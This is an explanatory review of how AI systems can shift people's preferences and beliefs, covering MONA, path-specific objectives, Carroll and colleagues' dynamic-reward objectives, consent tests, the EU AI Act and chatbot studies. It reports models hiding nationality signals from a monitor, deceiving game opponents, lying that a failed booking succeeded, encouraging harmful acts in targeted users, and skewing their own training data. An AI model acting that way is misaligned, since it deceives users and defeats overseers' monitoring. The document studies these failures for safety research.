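The main successor to this work since 2025 is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which trains language-model agents on each action separately. An action's score is its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent can therefore follow long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step helps.

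The researchers prove that such an agent has a control incentive over its present state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not over later states or rewards. They describe Everitt and colleagues' recommender as a special case with no reward from the environment.

In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from its own rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With the new method, the model's decisions were about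 as good as they could be without using nationality.

The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on results. They passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarded the rewrite if the decision was good. A recommender could fail in the same way. Editors could approve a list of videos in advance, but if their approval depended on clicks weeks later, the recommender would again benefit from changing its users' preferences.

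The method does not prevent manipulation within a single step, such as telling a user what she wants to hear, and an agent may also gain by misleading the overseer. An agent trained this way will usually get less measured reward than one trained ordinarily, because it can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using the method for the systems of the time. None of their three experiments involved changes in human preferences.

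### When influence is the task

Sometimes people want a system to influence them. Krueger and colleagues point out that a collision warning is useful only if drivers react to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly argues that a forecast that affects what it predicts can match the outcomes and still be a poor one, and that a good predictor has to steer events actively.

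Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees the move and decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Without a safeguard, the player learned to defend even when weak, which deceived the opponent. The path-specific objective ignored the move's effect on the opponent, so the player learned to retreat when weak. By the game's payoffs, honesty lowers the player's average score only from 2.9 to 2.8.

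In the second game, the player knows a number that its partner has to guess, and usually earns points when the partner guesses correctly. One time in ten, it can earn more by misleading the partner. The path-specific player learned nothing, because its only way to earn points was to influence the partner. An alternative called shielding checked each new policy for deception in every possible situation and rejected the deceptive ones, so the player learned to report the number honestly. Checking every situation is possible in a tiny game but would quickly become impractical in a realistic one.

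A path-specific objective that treats users' opinions as the delicate state would have the same trouble when applied to a tutor or a public health campaign. If the system can do its job only by changing what people believe, the objective gives it nothing to learn from. Designers could treat only some beliefs as delicate, but a lesson on climate science can change both a student's knowledge and her politics.

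### Compared with a penalty

A penalty can catch side effects. If an accurate feed happens to radicalize its users, an estimate of their preferences may reveal the change, and the penalty would then lower the feed's score. A path-specific objective would leave the score unchanged. But a penalty measured from people's initial preferences also gives a system a reason to keep them as they are, and a path-specific objective doesn't.

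If a penalty's weight is too low, a large enough reward can outweigh it. A path-specific objective avoids this problem because it doesn't count reward gained through the delicate state, however large.

Designers could combine the two approaches by training a recommender with a path-specific objective, then estimating how far it would shift preferences and rejecting it if the estimated shift exceeded a limit such as Kanwal and Tran's influence budget. The estimate would be more trustworthy than one used as a penalty, because training would not have rewarded the recommender for making it small. But if designers tried many versions and released the first one to pass, they would again be selecting for a low estimate.

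## Deciding which preference changes are acceptable

A good tutor changes what students care about, and therapy often aims to change what a patient wants. Designers can't distinguish these cases from manipulation by the size of the preference change. They also have to decide whose approval makes a change acceptable, when that person has to give it, and which of that person's preferences count if they have changed.

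In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it overrules one of her two requests. In another version, the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content. She would now approve of the assistant's influence, but only because that influence changed her preferences.

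### A model in which a person's rewards can change

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ, which include anything that affects her judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
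- A, the actions open to the AI system
- T, the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action
- R_θ, a reward function for each cognitive state, which gives the ratings she would make in that state

One event can therefore have several ratings, and the model doesn't specify which of them count. Designers have to choose an objective that does.

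In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the content at −100, even for times when he would be a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at 100, even for times when he would not be one. The table covers three steps, with Bob starting in his natural state, and gives doing nothing a value of 0 for simplicity.

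| Policy | Total by natural Bob's ratings | Total by influenced Bob's ratings | Total by Bob's ratings at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show it at the first step only | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Always show it | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Each time the content is shown, the total falls by 100 under natural Bob's ratings and rises by 100 under influenced Bob's. The uniquely best policy is therefore never to show it under natural Bob's ratings, and always to show it under influenced Bob's. No policy is best under both sets of ratings, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

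If natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should arguably rate the content far below −100. But influenced Bob could then raise his own rating in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Better measurement wouldn't remove the conflict, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of both sets of ratings.

### Choosing one version of the person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Real-time reward adds up the person's ratings at each step, based on her preferences at the time. It seems fair because the person who lives through a moment gets to judge it, and it is roughly what recommenders maximize when trained on clicks over long horizons. In Bob's case, however, it favours always showing conspiracy content once there are more than two steps, because influenced Bob's ratings then outweigh natural Bob's single −100.

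Real-time reward can even be higher under influence that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her natural state, but rates them at 25 and 20 once influenced. She prefers inaction in both states. Inaction for ten steps gives a total reward of 50. Influencing her for nine steps and then stopping gives 0 + 8 × 20 + 25, or 185, because she rates both options higher once influenced.

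Final reward rates every step by the preferences the person has at the end. This is appealing because people often judge events better in hindsight. But it ignores everything the person wanted earlier, so a system can increase its reward by making them end up approving of whatever it did. In Bob's case, it favours manipulation even with only one step.

Initial reward judges every step by the preferences a person started with. This can lock people in, as in the earlier case where Bob was already a conspiracy theorist. It can also push people away from their initial preferences, even though it seems to remove any reason to change them. For example, a system that serves the initial ambition of the would-be poet, whom the paper calls Derek, will encourage him to take up poetry and keep him at it, although he will then rate that life at −10 per step. It would do so even if he came to rate it at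 −1,000.

Privileged reward uses a single set of preferences that designers consider correct, such as what the person would want if fully informed. This works well if the designers choose well, but nobody has a reliable way to find the correct preferences. The system may also lead the person away from the chosen preferences, as it would if designers chose Derek's ambition.

### Short and long horizons

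Myopic reward counts only how the person rates the current step under her current preferences. Like other short-sighted training, it removes the AI's incentive to accept an early loss for a later gain.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result that supports this approach for a person with two possible cognitive states who can't return to her original state once a system has changed her, in a world without chance events. Suppose that after the change, some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step than any policy could earn without it. Then, over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change her, because the reward lost in changing her is limited while the gain keeps growing. The politics feed in the two-topic example became worthwhile after 12 days for the same reason, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can return to his natural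 state.

Shortening a system's planning horizon to prevent one type of influence can make another type worthwhile for the system. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a user who trusts the recommender rates clickbait above ordinary news, but seeing it makes her lose that trust. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will show clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon can avoid it because its objective includes the later loss. In another example, influence is worthwhile for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones.

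A recommender that chooses one video at a time may also account for what happens after that video. Suppose it always picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session. The length of that session depends partly on what the recommender shows next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the platform keeps retraining the recommender and its predictions become accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy that long-horizon training would produce.

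### Judging by natural preferences

The natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the system had done nothing. If those preferences are uncertain, it uses a probability-weighted average of the possible scores. The 2022 penalty used a version of this reward that replaced inaction with a random feed, and one form of Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective is similar. The natural-shift reward avoids permanent lock-in because its standard changes as the person would have changed on her own.

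But this objective doesn't limit how far the person's actual preferences move. As the discussion of no-op baselines showed, a system optimising it would turn Derek into a poet, and his unhappiness would not affect the score. Clickbait causes a similar failure. A user who had seen only ordinary news would still trust the recommender and rate clickbait highly. The objective uses those trusting preferences to score every piece of clickbait, so it favours showing clickbait at every step, however much trust the actual user loses.

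The objective also cannot credit improvements on how people would otherwise have developed. If Charlie, the user of the therapy chatbot, would never have questioned his unhealthy patterns of thought on his own, his natural preferences would be no better a guide than his initial ones.

Constrained real-time reward maximizes real-time reward using only policies that leave each possible course of the person's cognitive states exactly as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. This amounts to an influence budget of zero. It also closes the averaging loophole in Kanwal and Tran's budget, because it compares probabilities instead of averages.

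Under this objective, the system can do very little. In most of the paper's examples, inaction is the only optimal policy. A tutor couldn't make a student more interested in mathematics, even if the student asked. If cognitive states include beliefs, telling someone that her favourite café has closed would break the rule too. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in belief generally shouldn't count as changes in reward, but they doubt that current methods can separate the two reliably.

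### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD, the last of the eight objectives, allows influence if every version of the person accepts the policy. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if

E[total reward by R_θ under π] ≥ E[total reward by R_θ under inaction]

for every reachable cognitive state θ, meaning every state that at least one policy has some chance of producing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

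Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The self who becomes a cook prefers cooking and the self who becomes a teacher prefers teaching, but all possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to encourage either career but doesn't determine which. It compares each self's ratings only with that self's other ratings, so 10 points from the cook needn't mean the same as 10 from the teacher.

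The table shows what seven of the objectives recommend when Bob starts in his natural state. The clickbait column assumes two steps. The table omits privileged reward because its recommendations depend on which preferences designers choose.

| Objective | Show Bob conspiracy content? | Encourage Derek to be a poet? | Show clickbait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes, with more than two steps | No | At the last step |
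| Final | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No |
| Initial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Myopic | No | Yes | Yes, while the user trusts it |
| Natural-shift | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | No | No | No |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No |

A system can't satisfy ParetoUD by manipulating Bob into approving, because natural Bob's objection still counts. But the rule also gives a veto to selves that only manipulation could produce. Suppose natural Bob would welcome a fact-checking service, but would hate it if he were turned into a conspiracy theorist. ParetoUD forbids the service if some policy could change him in that way, even if nobody intends to use that policy. More persuasive systems can change people in more ways, so the rule permits them to do less. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may often be the only policy that satisfies the rule, and suggest that designers should then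 reconsider whether to build the system.

ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In an example that Carroll and colleagues call implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and rates his situation at −1. A system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units, drinks two, and rates his situation at −5. Under ParetoUD, the system should do this. Each possible self compares drinking more with drinking less at its own fixed level of anxiety, so the harm of becoming more anxious cancels out. Carroll and colleagues call this result hard to assess, but frightening someone until he feels worse is close to what a safeguard against manipulation should prevent.

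No formula can fully solve the problem, because cases with the same numbers can call for different answers. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she does when she is energized. This example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would accept some nudging of Diana but no attempt to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. An objective that uses only the ratings and the probabilities of change has to treat both cases alike. Designers would need other information, such as whether Diana signed up for the trainer and whether she can switch it off.

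### Consent before the change

A simple rule would be to allow only changes the person agreed to in advance, because consent given before the influence started can't be a result of it. For example, a student can ask a tutor to make her more interested in mathematics, and a smoker can ask for help to stop wanting cigarettes.

A person's consent to a preference change can be a product of earlier influence. A recommender that has spent a year making someone fonder of politics could then ask whether she wants more. She might also agree each month to a slightly more partisan feed, and each feed would influence her next decision. After two years she could hold views that she would have refused at the start. Designers could prevent this by asking for consent to the total change rather than to each step, but they would need a reliable forecast to tell her what that change would be.

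Consent also has to be informed. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, list four requirements for an informed decision: the person comprehends it, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and understands the AI's influence on her. These requirements are hard to meet when the decision is about changing one's values. Some philosophers argue that people have no rational basis for a decision that will transform them, because they would judge the outcome by values they don't yet have.

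Requiring strict prior consent would also forbid changes that nobody requested but many people would welcome, such as a new interest in jazz after a chance recommendation. And it would give a person's earlier self power over their later self. If Alice's first instruction binds her assistant forever, she can't relax it when she decides it was too strict. Another problem is that an AI enforcing this rule could influence people who never consented to its influence.

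### Approval afterwards

Governments face a similar question when they nudge people, for example by listing healthy food first on a menu. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed the "as judged by themselves" test. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that a nudge passes this test, and so is legitimate, if the person would assent to it afterwards with all the evidence, plenty of time and no irrational ways of thinking. Nobody carries out the test under these ideal conditions, so designers have to predict the person's answer.

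Even for ordinary choices, the prediction depends on what counts as irrational. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension because he cares little about his distant future, and a nudge gets him to pay £200. The ideal version of him would probably approve if caring so little about the future is irrational, but might not if it is a reasonable preference. Designers can therefore decide the result by choosing the theory of rationality.

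The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself raised a more serious problem for nudges that change people's values. In Pettigrew's example, a person prefers to remain child-free but knows that bonding with an adopted child would reverse this preference. If a government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad it did, so the nudge passes the test. It still seems wrong, because the government gave him a new goal and then used that goal to justify the nudge. Better evidence and clearer thinking don't solve this problem, because his new love for the child isn't a mistake in reasoning.

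Pettigrew also discusses Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will have an extremely high chance of developing aggressive cancer at around age 40, but a child conceived in three months would face no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't. Her later gladness seems a bad reason not to wait. If a recommender passes the test because its users are happy with their new politics, their happiness would be an equally weak reason to accept the change.

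One simple fix is to require that the person approve of the change both before and after it happens. This would rule out nudging the child-free person and showing Bob conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues say ParetoUD generalizes a similar test to policies that act over many steps. But Pettigrew considers the simple version inadequate. He proposes instead that a person make such decisions using a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves, and that a nudge be beneficial by that average both before and after it happens.

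A simplified example with invented numbers and no past selves shows how the weights matter. A woman's present self rates adopting at 4 and remaining child-free at 6. As a parent, she would rate adopting at 9. If she stayed child-free, her future self would still rate that life at 6. If her present self has weight w and her future self has the rest, adopting scores 4w + 9(1 − w) and remaining child-free scores 6. Adopting scores higher when w is below 0.6, so she can have good reason to adopt even though her present self would rather not.

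This gives reasonable results for ordinary life, but a manipulator could exploit it. If a system can create a future self who rates its influence at 100 instead of 9, the combined score favours influence unless w is above about 0.98. Designers could give no weight to selves produced by manipulation, but they would first have to identify those selves. Carroll and colleagues point out that people who reassess the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

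### What people want to want

Another approach judges a preference change by the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may crave cigarettes and wish that he didn't. Reducing the craving brings his desires closer to what he wants them to be, while a company that strengthens it moves them further away. Similarly, someone who gets angry at every headline might want to become calmer.

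In the dynamic-reward model, reward functions rate actions and states of the world but can't directly rate a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such ratings. In the water example, the man could then say that he wants to drink more but doesn't want to become more anxious, and a version of ParetoUD extended to use these ratings could reject the policy for that reason.

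Checking a preference change against a person's meta-preferences, or what they want to want, is most useful when the system has not changed those too. An economist's account of welfare that Carroll and colleagues cite depends on the same condition. If conspiracy content makes Bob enjoy conspiracy theories and also makes him proud to be a person who sees through official lies, the change will pass this test because he now wants to enjoy them. Designers could use the meta-preferences he recorded beforehand, but would then have to decide how long those should apply.

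Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals to identity and values, and argue that people should endorse changes to their values on reflection. A system could check whether a proposed change fits the deeper, slower-changing layers, which are probably harder to alter in a few weeks. That protection would weaken over several years. Their review also shows that the way people are asked about their preferences can affect the answer. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. A platform that writes its own question about whether users endorse a change could therefore produce some of the approval it reports.

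### How the change came about

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In Ammann's view, legitimacy depends on how a change happens rather than on what the new values are. Ammann tentatively proposes self-determination as the criterion, meaning how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it.

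In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third watches many jazz videos that a recommender happens to show him. A measure of preference shift could give all three the same score, but most people would object only to the cult. The recommender is a borderline case because nobody coerced the viewer, but he never set out to change and the platform profits from his viewing.

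Under this criterion, the cult member's later love of jazz doesn't make the process legitimate, which avoids the main weakness of relying on approval afterwards. But the criterion is hard to apply when the influence has removed the wish to stop. A user can close an app at any time, but its feed may have made her unwilling to close it. Designers could pause the influence for a month and then ask her whether she wants to resume. That might show whether her approval depended on habit or excitement, but it wouldn't reverse a lasting change in her values.

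Self-determination is also a matter of degree, and Ammann doesn't offer it as a complete account. Children don't choose most of the values they learn from parents and teachers. A strict test would reject much of ordinary upbringing, but loosening it might allow the changes the recommender causes. Still, the criterion gives designers a reason to record facts that a preference score omits, such as who started the process, whether the person knew about it and how easily she could leave.

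### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach from both a preference-shift penalty and these tests of approval. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

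The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban can apply even if no human intended to deceive anyone. This matters for recommenders because a learning algorithm may arrive at a manipulative technique that nobody designed. The guidelines exempt lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but requires explaining the system's objectives and how it works. Systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm generally fall outside the ban.

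The two-topic feed would probably be lawful under these conditions. It makes a user prefer politics by showing her a lot of it, and the size of that change doesn't matter without deception or serious harm. A system that used a hidden technique to get her to make one ruinous investment could be unlawful even if her preferences stayed the same. A preference-shift penalty would lower the feed's score but not the second system's.

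A person's later approval doesn't automatically make a banned technique lawful, because endorsement isn't part of the legal test. But regulators still have to show impaired choice and actual or likely harm, and both will be hard to show if a system has slowly changed someone's political views and she is content with them. Regulators also have to judge what she would otherwise have decided, which is the legal version of the baseline problem.

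Franklin and colleagues criticized a June 2023 draft of the Act for covering the distortion of behaviour but not of preferences. They pointed out that a system could alter someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later, when the connection would be hard to trace. They proposed banning systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. The final Act still refers only to behaviour. Their proposal would narrow the gap, but regulators would need to distinguish distorting a preference from changing it through education, therapy or argument.

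The 2023 draft exempted approved therapy with specific informed consent. The final Act moved the issue to a recital, an explanatory passage before the binding articles. The recital says the ban should not affect medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent. Therapy may therefore change what a patient wants, but only under outside rules about who may treat people and how. AI tutors and recommenders have no equally settled professional standards, so their designers would have to decide for themselves which changes to exempt from a penalty.

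## Measuring and reducing influence in conversational AI

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a recommender does. The recommender in the 2022 penalty experiment chose among six types of slate, whereas a chatbot can write almost any reply and adapt the next one to the user's answer. A recommender makes someone fonder of politics mainly by showing her a lot of it, but a chatbot can also give her reasons, correct her factual errors, flatter her or frighten her.

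Shifts in preferences are also harder to estimate in conversation. The 2022 method inferred preferences from the items that users chose from known lists, but a conversation has no such list. A user may ask a follow-up question, change the subject or press a thumbs-up button, but none of these shows which other replies she would have preferred. Researchers have therefore mostly asked people about their beliefs before and after a chat. However, a chatbot is often supposed to change beliefs, as when it corrects a mistake.

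### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded for user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, training made the model more likely to give replies that had earned a thumbs-up and less likely to give those that had earned a thumbs-down.

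The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, its travel-booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style chats it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and in political chats it agreed with even the most extreme views.

Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users who would. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while treating the other 98% appropriately. It could identify the 2% from background details about each user, even when those details did not describe the user as gullible. An average would hide this targeting. If a chatbot moved 2% of its users by 30 points and did not affect the rest, the average shift would be only 0.6 points.

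Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was consistently the best. In the booking setting, with this filtering, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original.

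These experiments used small models and simulated users, so they can't show how often real users would reward manipulation. They do show that short-sighted training can still produce manipulation. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the model learned to manipulate because the reward came almost immediately. A preference-shift penalty would also have missed much of the harm, because the therapy users already wanted to do something harmful and the travellers wanted the same trip after the lie as before.

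### Belief change in experiments with people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured the influence of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while others read cards with one-sided information. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of moving people towards one answer. They also told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive anyone in another. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

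On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions and won petition signatures more often than the cards did. The version instructed to manipulate used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but it was not significantly more effective. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups correlated with more. The model had the most influence on investments and the least on supplements, where one version strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did.

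The group that read cards provides a baseline, so this design comes close to measuring an induced shift. But the cards were one-sided too, so the results show how much more a chat moves people than one-sided text does. The chat's effect compared with neutral information was probably larger. Akbulut and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure includes changes caused by good arguments, which they don't regard as manipulation.

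In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied everyday advice by recruiting 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each participant chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as selling something or making the user dependent on it. In others it had a hidden benevolent aim or no hidden aim. Some versions also used the participant's personal details. Before and after the chat, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

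The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction. Some of this change may be simple inconsistency, so the chats without a hidden aim would be a suitable baseline for estimating how much the hidden aim caused.

### Predicting belief change from a conversation

A company can't survey users after each of the many thousands of conversations in a training run, so it would need a program that predicts belief change from the text. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The bias column shows how far the predicted changes were above or below the real ones on average.

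| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average error, in points | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

The correlations show that the text contains information about whose beliefs will change. But the ratings typically moved by about 16 points, so a program that always predicted no change would have an average error of about that size. Only GPT-4o clearly did better than this. Adding participants' demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference. Newer models may predict better, but these predictions are too inaccurate for judging a single conversation.

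These predictors could be more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot over thousands of conversations, because random errors would mostly cancel out, though errors that depend on the chatbot's style would remain. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 for personalized chats with a harmful aim, but all four models did worst on personalized chats with a benevolent aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious persuasion is easier to predict. If so, a predictor could underestimate the influence of a subtler chatbot, however many conversations it scored.

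Programs that detect manipulative language are an even poorer substitute. Shen and colleagues applied nine scores from earlier research to the same conversations. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was just 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that more manipulative tactics did not reliably produce more influence. A penalty on manipulative wording could therefore make a chatbot sound more respectful without reducing its effect on people's beliefs.

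A company could also survey people directly for each version it considers releasing. In the advice study, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, a trial would need roughly 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two chatbots. A company could afford such a trial before a major release, but trials would be far too slow to provide a reward during training.

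### What Claude's users approve of

In experiments, researchers assign people a topic and a chatbot, so the results can't show how often this influence occurs in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to look for conversations that could disempower the user, meaning that she could come away with false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values.

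Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any type appeared in about 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of chats about software. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. That is probably an underestimate, because they analysed each conversation separately and people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

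In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret. Users may therefore reward harmful influence as long as they don't notice the harm, which makes the incentive in the 2024 simulation more plausible. However, the ratings cover whole conversations and can't show whether the same users would have preferred a different reply.

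Companies often train a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward instead of relying on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and checked which replies the preference model scored highest. Selecting replies by these scores did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

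This is better than a reward that encourages such replies, but it means ordinary training may do little to remove them. The prompts were artificial, and the program that judged the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one reply added a phrase such as "you know best". Training against this judge could teach a chatbot to add such phrases without changing its advice.

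### A model that skews its own training data

Preference models learn from comparisons between replies, which usually come from the language model being trained. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed how this can reinforce an unwanted bias. They trained a model to answer certain prompts with either good replies that contained the word "AI" or poor replies that did not. GPT-4.1 then compared the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred reply contained the word in 41.2% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.1%. Human raters showed a similar pattern.

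These comparisons record which reply is better but not why. A reward model trained on them came to favour the word itself, and scored the reply containing it higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. After reinforcement learning, the share of the language model's replies containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. The researchers also created models with nine other biases, including populism, militarism and promotion of particular brands. All nine grew stronger when a reward model selected the best of several replies.

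Using an independent reward model did not solve the problem. Four such models did not score replies higher for using the word "AI", but selecting replies by their scores still made the word more common because the replies containing it were better. Two reward models designed to resist misleading patterns limited the bias to 59% and 67% of replies, but also lost much of the improvement in quality. The bias did not grow when the researchers made replies with and without the word equally good.

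Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias deliberately, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. If it did, approval ratings could make a chatbot more partisan even if no rater wanted that. For example, if the chatbot's clearest explanations also favoured one party, raters who chose the clearest explanation would reward the slant as well.

Measuring users' political views separately could reveal this effect, which is a good reason to measure shifts as well as approval. But a predictor of belief change trained only on this chatbot's conversations would have the same problem, because it couldn't separate the effect of the clarity from that of the slant. Designers would need conversations in which the slant varied and the quality stayed the same.

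### Could measured belief change serve as a penalty?

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with a penalty for predicted changes in users' beliefs. The chatbot can give a plain answer, press the user openly, or frame the facts in a subtly one-sided way. In this example, which uses invented numbers, its reward is an approval score minus two points for each point of predicted change.

| Reply | Approval | True change | Predicted change | Score with predicted change | Score with true change |
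|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 60 | 2 | 2 | 56 | 56 |
| Open pressure | 75 | 12 | 11 | 53 | 51 |
| Subtle framing | 72 | 10 | 4 | 64 | 52 |

Training would favour the plain answer if measurement were perfect. With this predictor, the penalty stops the open pressure, but training favours the subtle framing instead. In the booking experiment, filtering out harmful replies similarly led to discouragement in place of lies. Designers could survey people to check the finished chatbot, retrain the predictor on the new conversations and repeat the process. This would correct some errors, but the chatbot could learn to exploit new ones in each round of training.

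Even if belief change could be measured perfectly, penalizing it would be a poor safeguard on its own. Suppose a user rates the statement that antibiotics cure colds at 80. A chatbot that answered accurately might lower her rating to 20 and be penalized for the 60-point change, while one that agreed with her would not be penalized, so the penalty would encourage sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that uncritical agreement was the most common way in which conversations risked distorting users' view of reality. When the tram app's baseline was users' initial preferences, it had the same incentive to hold support at 40%.

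A better baseline would be what the user would believe after consulting a reliable source. If a good medical reference would also bring her to 20, the accurate answer counts as no shift and the agreement counts as a shift of 60. This could work for factual questions with well-established answers. For a question such as how much a country should spend on defence, choosing the source would mean deciding which opinions people ought to reach.

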